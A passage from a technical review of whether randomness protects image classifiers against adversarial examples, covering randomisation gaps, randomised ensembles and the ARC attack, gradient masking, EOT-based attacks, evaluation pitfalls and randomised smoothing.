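Every linear classifier has a risk of at least 1/3. If it fails at the positive point, its risk is at least 1/2. If it protects that point, it can protect only one of the others, because no straight line can separate the positive point from two others while staying more than 1 away from all three.

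The mixture does better because of the point at (0, −2). Both models are vulnerable there, but to perturbations in different directions. At this point v is 1 and m is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. The point makes up 1/6 of the data, so the average gap is 1/12, and 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

At (0, −2), this advantage exists only for budgets between about 0.59 and 1.05. A smaller budget is not enough to reach either model's boundary, and a larger one allows a single perturbation to fool both models.

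A simple deterministic rule also beats the mixture. If the defender answers "positive" only when both linear models do, no perturbation within the budget causes an error at any of the four points, and the risk is 0. This rule is not linear, so the comparison with linear classifiers excludes it. In this example, the benefit comes from having two models with different weaknesses, and combining their answers works better than choosing between them at random.

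### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, randomness can help even a defender who can use any classifier. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study the randomisation gap, which is the lowest risk any deterministic classifier can reach minus the lowest risk any randomised classifier can reach.

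One of their examples has five equally common inputs, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same spot, but cannot do this with inputs that are not neighbours. At a shared spot, the classifier has no way to know which of the two inputs it has received. Let qᵢ be the probability that input i gets its correct label under the worst attack. The probabilities of the two labels at the shared spot add up to at most 1, so for any two neighbours

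qᵢ + qⱼ ≤ 1

For a deterministic classifier, each q is 0 or 1, so it cannot protect two neighbours. In a ring of five it can protect at most two inputs, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can toss a fair coin between the two possible labels at every shared spot, which makes every q, and therefore the risk, 1/2. No classifier can do better, because adding up the limits for the five pairs of neighbours gives 2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅) ≤ 5, so the average q is at most 1/2.

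The gap of 1/10 exists because five is odd. In a ring of six, a deterministic classifier can protect every second input and also reach a risk of 1/2. With only two classes, neighbours in a ring must belong to opposite classes, so every ring has an even number of inputs and no such gap arises. Voting does not close the gap in the ring of five, because the vote at a shared spot is tied and any fixed way of breaking the tie leaves one of the two inputs unprotected.

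The gap can be much larger than 1/10. Take K equally common inputs of K different classes in K-dimensional space, with each input at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. Any two inputs are √2 apart. With an ℓ2 budget of 1/√2, or about 0.707, the attacker can move any two of them to the point halfway between them, but cannot bring three to the same spot. Every pair is now in conflict, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one input and its risk is at least 1 − 1/K. A randomised classifier can still give every input a q of 1/2, since each shared spot involves only two classes. The randomisation gap is therefore at least

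(1 − 1/K) − 1/2 = 1/2 − 1/K

This is 1/6 for three classes and 0.4 for ten.

In the same construction, the attacker can bring m inputs to one spot once the budget reaches √((m − 1)/m), and m classes must then share a total probability of 1. The table gives the best possible accuracy under attack for ten classes.

| ℓ2 budget | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
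| below 0.707 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.707 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.816 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.866 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.949 | 10% | 10% |

In this example, the randomised classifier's accuracy falls more gradually as the perturbation budget grows because of the randomness itself, and it loses no accuracy at small budgets. This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that unpredictability protects. The example is also very artificial, since every class is equally close to every other and each has only one possible input.

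### Which data sets could benefit

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also work out which patterns of conflict make a randomisation gap possible. Draw a dot for each input, and join two dots if they have different classes and the attacker can move both inputs to the same spot. Randomness can help only if the drawing contains at least one of these patterns:

- a group of inputs in which every pair is in conflict, although the attacker cannot bring the whole group to one spot
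- a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of inputs, with no conflicts except between neighbours, or the reverse of such a ring, in which all pairs except neighbours are in conflict

If a pattern is present, some set of input frequencies will produce a gap, but the actual frequencies in a data set may not. Deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method probably does not exist.

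The first pattern cannot occur under the ℓ∞ norm, because the region the attacker can reach around each input is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common point. The construction with one input per axis therefore fails. Gaps close to 1/2 are still possible, but they require large and intricate networks of odd rings.

These results concern finite sets of points that the researchers constructed, so they do not show how often the patterns occur in real data. The conflict drawings come from earlier work by Dai and colleagues, who used them to calculate lower bounds on the error of any classifier rather than to compare random and deterministic ones. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, two photographs of different classes conflict only if they differ by no more than 16 levels at every pixel, which is a demanding condition.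 If a data set contains no such pairs, the best deterministic classifier and the best randomised one both have an adversarial risk of zero on it.

Neural networks are far from that ideal. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier was wrong on about half of the test pictures under attack, and conflicts between pictures are unlikely to explain many of those errors. If a random mixture helps in practice, the reason would have to be that existing networks are imperfect in different ways, like the two linear models in the four-point example.

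### A mixture that seemed to work

Pinot and colleagues tested this with a method they call boosted adversarial training. They trained one network on adversarial inputs in the usual way, then trained a second on inputs made to fool the first. For each query, the defender used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 80% rather than 83%. Its accuracy also seemed to fall much more slowly as the attack budget grew. Under an ℓ2 attack, both were 60% accurate at a budget of 0.4, but at 0.8 the mixture was 53% accurate and the single network 35%.

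Poor gradient estimates could not explain these results, because with only two networks the attacker can calculate the average loss exactly instead of estimating it from random draws. Pinot and colleagues used PGD on this average, which was the recommended way to attack a randomised defence.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack has a basic flaw. Suppose two linear models have boundaries at right angles, each 0.8 away from the input, and the budget is 1. Moving the input 0.8 towards either boundary fools that model, so the attacker can succeed half the time. But the average gradient points diagonally between the two boundaries. A diagonal step of length 1 moves the input only 0.71 towards each, and fools neither model. The mixture then appears 100% accurate under attack, when its true accuracy is 50%.

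For mixtures of linear models, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that PGD on the average loss is equivalent to PGD against a single linear model that may not be in the mixture. The attack can therefore miss a perturbation that works. More computation did not help on one CIFAR-10 mixture, where restarting the attack from ten random points gave a measured accuracy of 62.95%, compared with 61.10% for the plain version. The restarts found perturbations with a higher average loss, but these caused misclassification less often.

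Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each network, it estimates the shortest step across the nearest decision boundary and adds that step to the current perturbation. It keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. When all the models are linear and correct on the clean input, ARC is guaranteed to find a perturbation that makes at least one of them misclassify the input whenever such a perturbation exists, but it has no such guarantee for neural networks.

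The table compares the two attacks on mixtures that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with the 2020 method. All figures are accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

| Data and network | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
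| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the mixture goes from much more robust than the single network to less robust. Simple arithmetic could have exposed the problem without a new attack. The single network was also the first network in each mixture, where it answered about 90% of queries. Attacking only that network with ordinary PGD, and ignoring the second ResNet-20, would reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 10%, or about 51%, whereas the supposedly stronger attack had left it at 61%.

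Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained specifically to have different weaknesses. Perturbations designed for one network always fooled that network, but the others were still about 87% accurate on them. Even so, perturbations that fooled several networks at once were easy to find. When a mixture chose evenly among the three, PGD on the average loss reduced its accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%, which means that ARC's perturbations fooled more than 2.5 of the three networks on average. In an ideal case of matching pennies, no perturbation would fool more than one network, and the mixture would be right two-thirds of the time.

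### When a mixture is worth using

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, went on to work out when a mixture can help. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of two models, and let P be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either model but not both with one perturbation. A mixture has a lower risk than both models exactly when

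P > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case the best mixture is even, and its risk is (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. Otherwise the defender should always use the better model. This agrees with the matching penny formula, since the gap for an even mixture is 1/2 on each input counted in P. Vorobeychik and Li had also found, for spam filters, that the defender should either randomise evenly or not at all.

The condition explains why the 2020 method failed. Its second network had learned to resist attacks on the first but had no general robustness, so its risk was close to 1. An even mixture with such a network has a risk of at least 1/2, and reaches 1/2 only if no perturbation fools both networks. A mixture with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 could not have a lower risk than both the even mixture and the first network alone.

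If M models all have risk η, a mixture's risk can in theory be as low as η/M, so the possible benefit grows with the number of models. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, to get closer to this limit. It trains the networks in sequence, starting each new one as a copy of the previous one and training it on perturbations designed to fool the whole mixture. The mixture includes the new network, so that it does not become easy to attack.

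BARRE was tested with ARC, the attack that had defeated the earlier mixtures. On CIFAR-10, five ResNet-20 networks were 47.35% accurate under attack, compared with 41.99% for one adversarially trained network, and clean accuracy rose from 73.18% to 76.28%. Robust accuracy rose by 3.7 and 3.4 points for two larger types of network. Mixing therefore still gives some benefit under a stronger test, although ARC may miss perturbations that work.

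The benefit is far below the theoretical limit. Five networks, each with the single network's risk of 58%, could form a mixture with a risk of about 12%, but the actual risk was about 53%. Most of the gain needed no special training for the mixture. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, each adversarially trained on its own, reached 45.77% robust accuracy as a mixture, which is a risk of about 54%. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that it is very hard to make P large, because perturbations tend to transfer from one network to another.

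They also compared BARRE with MRBoost, a deterministic method that runs every network and adds up their scores. With four ResNet-20 networks, BARRE's random mixture was 46.44% accurate under attack and MRBoost's combination was 46.34% accurate. With four ResNet-18 networks, the accuracies were 52.13% and 52.15%. Choosing one network at random was about as robust as combining all four, and needed only a quarter of the computation per query.

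## The view that randomness mainly makes attacks look weak

Sceptics see the 2020 mixture of networks as a typical case. It looked robust only because PGD was bad at finding adversarial perturbations, and they expect most random defences to lose their advantage against better attacks too. They usually attribute this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial perturbations that still exist. An attack that follows those gradients fails, so the model looks robust.

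### How random draws disturb an attack

PGD follows the sign of the gradient at every step. If the model draws new noise each time it runs, each step's gradient reflects a single new draw.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value has a bell-shaped distribution over all possible draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. The attacker should raise this value, but a single draw gives a positive gradient only 54% of the time. In 100 steps, the attack moves the value up about 54 times and down about 46 times, for a net gain of about 8 steps. Chance alone can easily shift that total by 10 steps in either direction.

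Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. At each step the attacker runs the model m times with fresh draws t₁, …, tₘ and follows the mean of the gradients:

∇E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

The first equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attack therefore performs gradient ascent on the expected loss, which is smooth, rather than on the loss from a new random draw at each step. Averaging m draws divides the standard deviation by √m, so in the example the sign is right 84% of the time with 100 draws and 98% with 400. Each step takes m times as much computation.

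Small steps have a similar effect. If the attacker takes 1,000 steps, each a tenth as long, the pixel value drifts just as far in the right direction, but the random scatter falls by about two-thirds. An ordinary attack with enough short steps therefore averages over the noise without EOT.

### The defences that fell in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that had no proof of robustness. Seven depended on masked gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Three of the six completely defeated defences used randomness.

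Stochastic activation pruning sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random. Its developers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over 10 random draws at each, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031, or 8 brightness levels. Besides handling the noise, they had to fix a numerical fault in which division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode.

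Xie and colleagues' defence, which randomly resizes and pads images, kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. That attack had overfitted to the few fixed patterns it used. An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0%.

Another defence altered images before classification, for example by rebuilding them from small patches of other pictures. Its developers thought hiding the random choices from the attacker was particularly important. Some of the alterations had no usable gradient, so the attackers ran the defence normally but computed gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. This technique is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Combined with EOT, it reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

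For the defence that randomly resizes and pads images, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all 10 random draws. A model that still gave the right label on half of its draws would be wrong on all 10 only about once in 1,000 tries. The perturbations therefore worked on nearly every draw, so the attacker lost almost nothing by not knowing which pattern the defence would use.

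### Too little randomness to stop ordinary attacks

Researchers took these results to mean that random defences stop ordinary attacks and force the attacker to use EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They reran the published attacks on five defences without EOT, using one random draw per step and changing only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

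EOT was mostly unnecessary. Against random resizing and padding, 200 steps with one draw each succeeded on every image, whereas the 2018 attack had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. Against stochastic activation pruning, 500 gradients worked as well as 5,000 had. Success rates against the other three defences were 96.1%, 98.4% and 99.0%.

Gao and colleagues found the same with a simple defence of their own, which rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using 50 gradient computations per image, split into either 10 steps with 5 random draws each or 50 steps with one draw each. Both versions succeeded on 100% of the images, or 99.0% when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label.

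These results are worse for the defences than the 2018 ones, because an attacker did not need to know that the defence was random. They also change the sceptics' explanation, since the noise in these defences hid very little. The original tests overstated robustness mostly by running attacks too briefly or against the wrong target.

Stronger noise does make EOT worthwhile. Gao and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers that took a majority vote over 500 noisy copies. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels and aimed for a chosen wrong label. At σ = 0.25, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, 100 steps with 10 draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each, although both used 1,000 gradients.

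Even the better attack failed on most images. The certified radius cannot explain this, because the certificates at σ = 0.5 cover an ℓ2 distance of at most about 2, and changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 levels gives a distance of about 12. Either the base network did much better than the worst case or the attack was still too weak. Forcing a specific wrong label is also harder than causing any error, so the 40.3% success rate understates how often an attacker could succeed.

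### Robustness that disappears with training

Random changes to an image lower a network's accuracy, so developers usually train the network on images changed in the same way. If training works perfectly, the network gives an image the same label whatever the random draw. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance, and point out that a perfectly invariant network behaves as if it had no defence. Any protection must then come from imperfect invariance, or the errors that the random changes cause.

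They prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with standard deviation 1. The best classifier uses only the sign. The defence adds a random number to the input, and the developer can then refit the classifier to the altered inputs. The table gives results for added numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

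| Classifier | Correct on clean inputs | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random number added, classifier refitted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Refitted, vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the random defence helps, but less so as refitting and voting restore the lost accuracy. The second column is robust accuracy in the usual sense, and by that measure the random defence is harmful from the start. It seems to help in the last column only because it already misclassifies many of the inputs that an attacker could have changed. In this example, the undefended classifier has the highest accuracy under attack for every budget below 1.

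Experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, showed the same pattern. The BaRT defence passes each image through several randomly chosen transformations. A network using BaRT resisted many attacks before it was trained on transformed images. Training raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded on nearly every image. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, attackers could hardly ever force a chosen label on a network that had not trained on noise. They succeeded much more often after training, but the noise still gave some protection.

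The proof applies only to a classifier with a flat boundary, where averaging over noise does nothing, as the earlier linear example showed. It leaves out networks with thin regions of error, where a vote can correct mistakes. In the experiments where the attacker could aim for any wrong label, Gao and colleagues counted success only on images that the defended network labelled correctly before the attack. Before a network is trained with the noise, it labels only the easier images correctly, so some of its apparent robustness to these attacks may come from this selection.

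### An attack has to work on new draws

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer defend random networks against part of this criticism. The networks they study average their scores over a sample of random draws. An attacker computes a perturbation δ using one sample, but the network classifies the perturbed input using another. The decision boundary differs between the two samples, so the perturbation may point in a poor direction or be too small to cross the new boundary.

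For linear scores they give the exact condition under which the attack fails. On the defender's draws, let m be the lead of the correct class over a rival, let g be the length of the gradient of that lead, and let α be the angle between δ and the direction in which the lead falls fastest. The prediction survives if, for every rival class,

m / (g cos α) > ‖δ‖

The left side is the distance to the defender's boundary along the attacker's path. If the attacker's direction is perfect, α is zero and the distance is m/g. The distance doubles when α is 60 degrees, and at 90 degrees or more the attack never reaches the boundary, however large the perturbation.

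The angle between the attacker's gradient and the defender's depends on how much the gradient varies between draws. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a large random component widens the angle. Averaging over more draws shrinks the random component of the attacker's gradient. Suppose the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the average gradient. An attack based on one draw then needs to be about 3.2 times as long as an attack in the best direction to have the same effect. With 10 draws the factor is 1.4, and with 100 it is 1.04.

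Using more draws to classify an image barely changes this protection. More draws reduce the angle α but also shorten the defender's gradient g, and the average of g cos α stays the same. In one test, a network that randomly switched off 60% of its units in some layers was 47.2% accurate under attack when it classified with one draw and 47.0% accurate with 100.

Däubener and Fischer also argue that an attacker cannot remove the effect of randomness entirely, because the defender's gradient still varies even if the attacker averages over infinitely many draws. The angle α does still vary, but by their own calculation the average of g cos α then equals the length of the average gradient, so the attack makes as much progress on average as the best direction would allow. The remaining randomness moves the boundary further away on some draws and closer on others, which makes failure gradual but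 does not make the model more robust on average.

That argument holds for linear scores. For networks, they also prove a condition that allows limited curvature, but it guaranteed almost nothing for larger perturbations. The linear condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations.

In their experiments, accuracy under attack fell as the attacker used more draws, and networks with more variable gradients stayed more accurate even against 100 draws. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of length 0.3, the network that switched off 60% of its units was 47.0% accurate, compared with 42.8% for a similar network that switched off 30%. Each such comparison was between two random networks trained with different settings, so the difference could come from training rather than from unpredictability. Most attacks also took a single step.

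Sceptics can accept that an attacker who cannot know the random draws is at a disadvantage, which the definition of adversarial risk already allows for. They dispute how much of that disadvantage remains after proper averaging over the draws. *MOAT* (2026), a defence against inputs designed to slow image models down, relies on random resizing partly because EOT makes attacks slower and more computationally demanding. Athalye and colleagues reject added computation as evidence of robustness, arguing that a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to break instead of one.

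### Telling masked gradients from robustness

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps
- an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access
- attacks sometimes fail even with an unlimited budget
- random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget does not increase the success rate

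They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to assume that a defence was safe if it showed none of the signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds noise inside the network and learns how much to add.

One study compared noisy networks with the same network without noise, training all of them on adversarial inputs. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 4 brightness levels, the plain network was 50.9% accurate under ten steps of PGD and a noisy version was 60.6% accurate. When the attack averaged over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.5%. Every noisy variant tested fell below the plain network under the averaged attack, at two budgets and with two types of network.

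The noise had therefore made the networks less robust, although it raised clean accuracy from 78.1% to 82.0%. A likely reason is that the noise also weakened the attacks used in training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observed that adversarial training often protected networks less well when combined with a new defence, because the training attack no longer found good adversarial inputs.

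A more reliable check is to increase the number of steps and draws until accuracy stops falling. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did this with a defence that adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines scores from several layers. The table shows how its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures changed as they improved the attack, with pixel changes limited to 8 brightness levels.

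| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD against a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more draws, a different loss and other tuning | 11.3% |

The largest single drop, 21 points, came from replacing the defence's unusual rule for combining scores with a plain average. That rule involves no randomness, so noise was only part of the problem. The number of draws also mattered. In a separate test, accuracy kept falling until the attack used about 100 draws per step. The 2026 paper *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* used only 5 draws per step to test a new random defence.

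That defence's accuracy was still falling slowly, from 76.5% at 50 steps to 76.1% at 100, and its developers warn that stronger attacks may lower it further. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a better result for another defence that transforms its inputs. It stayed above 50% accuracy on two networks under attacks that used EOT and BPDA with a budget of 4 brightness levels, while BaRT fell below 10%. Both sets of figures come from the defences' own developers, as the 61.8% in the table originally did.

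Attacks need checking too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends fixing the random draw and attacking the resulting ordinary model. If the attack fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to randomness. If it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch how the success rate changes. As another check, Zhang and colleagues altered the model so that every input was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby. The defence's original test found one only 60% of the time. The first attack by Zhang's group was instead too permissive, because a programming error allowed perturbations larger than the budget.

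Attacks that use no gradients avoid gradient masking. They try many changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues found that such searches sometimes succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. But random outputs disrupt these searches too, because the attacker cannot tell whether the score fell because of the change or by chance. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) therefore averages several outputs at each step of Square Attack, a gradient-free method. The averaged attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older noise defence and 70% of the time against two others. A failed gradient-free attack is weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust unless the tester averaged the outputs in this way.

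Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic twin, a copy of the defence that reuses the same noise for every query. Its gradients do not change between runs, so an attacker can follow them without EOT. If the twin is as robust as the original, the robustness does not depend on fresh randomness. If the twin is much weaker, the original's randomness may have hidden a weakness, or the attacker may have exploited the twin's particular noise. Trying the same perturbations on fresh draws of noise helps to separate these explanations, because any that still work reveal a weakness that the random version had hidden.

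A deterministic model also allows a direct search for errors. An image has too many dimensions to search completely, so Lucas and colleagues pick one to six directions and test a grid of points along them, within the budget. With six directions and nine positions along each, the full grid has 531,441 points. They also test random points and run PGD in the same small space. If the grid finds errors that PGD misses, the gradients are misleading.

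They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradients become useless. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as the defence's purpose. The table shows the share of all known vulnerable images that each method found for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

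| Search method | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended network, PGD with 10 starts found every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On the defended network, it missed 14% of such images, and with one start it missed 37%. The difference was larger with six directions, where the grid found all such images and PGD with 20 starts missed 17%. These percentages show that the gradients mislead PGD, but not how many images were vulnerable in each network. The search also covers a tiny part of the space around each image, so finding no errors would be only weak evidence of robustness.

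### A defence from 2026 that hides its gradients

Some developers still mask gradients on purpose. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train five networks with different amounts of noise, add fresh Gaussian noise to each input at inference and combine the networks' answers. They say the inference noise is meant to obscure the gradients. They acknowledge that such defences create a false sense of security, so they add smoothing certificates.

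On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time against the five combined networks and 96.6% of the time against a single network trained for smoothing. The comparison favours the combination because Sadig and colleagues computed each perturbation against only one of the five networks before testing it on the group, while the single network faced perturbations designed for it. An attacker with full access would target the average of all five networks over many draws of noise. Sadig and colleagues report no such attack, and their three attacks all follow gradients, with no use of EOT or gradient-free search reported.

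Expectation over transformation (EOT), which researchers first developed for random changes to the input, averages over input noise in the same way as over any other noise. This counts against the argument, made by proponents of input noise, that an attacker can average out noise added to a network's scores but that noise added to the input is much harder to undo.

The certificates are better evidence, but they cover a different classifier, a vote under noise with σ between 0.25 and 1.0. The attacked version used inference noise of only 0.03. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 1.0, the method certified 20% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 11% for ordinary smoothing. But an ℓ∞ change of 0.03 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.66, and the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 was 15%. The certificates therefore don't cover most of the protection measured in the attack test. Using EOT to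 attack all five networks together, with and without the inference noise, would show how much of that protection is real.

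## Whether smoothed models lose accuracy more slowly under attack

Smoothed models usually lose accuracy more slowly than undefended ones as the perturbation budget grows. The reason is harder to identify because the models being compared tend to differ in several ways at once. The smoothed model was often trained on noisy inputs while the undefended one was not, it often starts from a lower clean accuracy, and it is often tested with an attack designed for ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks are a tougher comparison because they are robust without any noise. In a 2026 test on medical images, two smoothing methods did slightly worse than adversarial training under a standard set of attacks.

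### Early results on images

Cohen and colleagues compared their smoothed classifiers with an ordinary network that had the same architecture but was trained only on clean images. They attacked the ordinary network with DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack that searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers' certified accuracy was substantially higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack.

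Weak attacks cannot explain this gap, because a certificate can only understate the smoothed model's accuracy under attack, and a better attack than DeepFool could only lower the ordinary network's measured accuracy. Noise could explain part of the gap through training, though, because the base classifiers had trained on noisy images and the comparison includes no noise-trained network without the vote.

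The best ImageNet results at different radii also come from different models. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the best model used a noise level of σ = 0.25 and had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, the best model used σ = 0.5, with 37% certified and 57% clean accuracy, and at 3.0 it used σ = 1.0, with 12% and 44%. Certified accuracy declines gradually across these results, but no single model achieves all of them, and the deployer has to choose σ before the attack. The guarantees of the σ = 0.25 model don't reach a radius of 1.0, while the σ = 1.0 model mislabels more than half of the clean images.

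Cohen and colleagues also attacked one smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its guarantees. For each picture that the model labelled correctly and certified to a radius R, they ran a version of PGD with a budget larger than R. The attack succeeded on only some of the pictures, whereas an attack just beyond R can always succeed against a linear classifier. This means that the smoothed network did better than that worst case or that PGD missed perturbations that work.

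Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with three earlier ways of proving robustness. The strongest came from Wong and colleagues, who in 2018 trained deterministic networks to be provably robust. With the same small network as its base, smoothing certified more pictures at all but the smallest radii, and with a 110-layer base it did so at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute smoothing's advantage with the small network to a side effect of Wong and colleagues' training method, which restricts networks so heavily that many weights become exactly zero. Smoothing does not restrict its base network in this way.

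### An attack aimed at the vote

Early attacks on smoothed models were weak partly because they maximised the wrong quantity. Let F(x) be the probability that the base network gives to the correct class. An attacker can average the losses of many noisy copies, or take the loss of their average:

average of the losses: E[ −log F(x + δ + η) ]

loss of the average: −log E[ F(x + δ + η) ]

The average of the losses and the loss of the average can favour very different perturbations. Suppose that F is 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. Lowering the second value to 0.0001 raises the average of the losses by 1.15 but achieves nothing, because that copy is already mislabelled. Lowering the first value to 0.4 could change a vote, yet it raises the average of the losses by only 0.41. An attacker who maximises this average therefore wastes effort on copies that the network already mislabels.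 The loss of the average rises by 0.001 when the second value falls and by 0.81 when the first does, so maximising it directs the attacker to the copy whose vote could change.

Cohen and colleagues had found it ineffective to attack the average of the losses on noisy copies of an input, so Salman and colleagues attacked the loss of the average prediction instead. They ran 20 steps of PGD against Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. With only one noisy copy per step, the attack did worse than ordinary PGD against the base classifier, and it needed many more copies to bring accuracy close to the certified level. If a study attacks a smoothed model with one noisy copy per step, accuracy may therefore decline slowly more because the attack is weak than because the model is robust.

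The same researchers used this attack to train better base classifiers. The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius, before and after the change in training.

| ℓ2 radius | Training on noise | Training on noise and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 16% |

The vote and the certification method were the same in both columns, so the improvement of 11 to 16 points came from training alone. Accuracy still falls by 57 points between the first radius and the last in both columns. At the last radius, however, the new models kept 22% of their accuracy at 0.25, while the old ones kept 7%. The new models are clearly better at every radius, but whether they lose accuracy more slowly depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting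 accuracy.

Training on larger perturbations can also lower certified accuracy at small radii while raising it at large ones, as Salman and colleagues found.

They also compared smoothed networks with deterministic ones under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2 brightness levels. The third column lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
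| Smoothed, Salman and colleagues | 86.2% | 68.2% | 18.0 |
| Single network trained for a guarantee, Wong and Kolter | 68.3% | 53.9% | 14.4 |
| Several such networks combined, Wong and Kolter | 64.1% | 63.6% | 0.5 |
| Interval bound propagation, another method of training for a guarantee | 70.2% | 50.0% | 20.2 |

The combined deterministic networks lose by far the least accuracy as the attack budget grows, only half a point. The smoothed model loses 18 points but is still the better choice, because it is 22 points more accurate on clean pictures and 4.6 points more accurate at the full budget. The comparison covers only networks with guarantees, so it leaves out ordinary adversarial training, which usually has none.

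### Adding a vote to adversarially trained networks

*Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes one of the first attempts to use smoothing to raise measured robustness without providing certificates. The researchers began with networks trained on adversarial inputs, with random noise in their weights. They trained some of these further with noise on the input, then combined the outputs of several noisy runs, either by a vote or by averaging the class probabilities.

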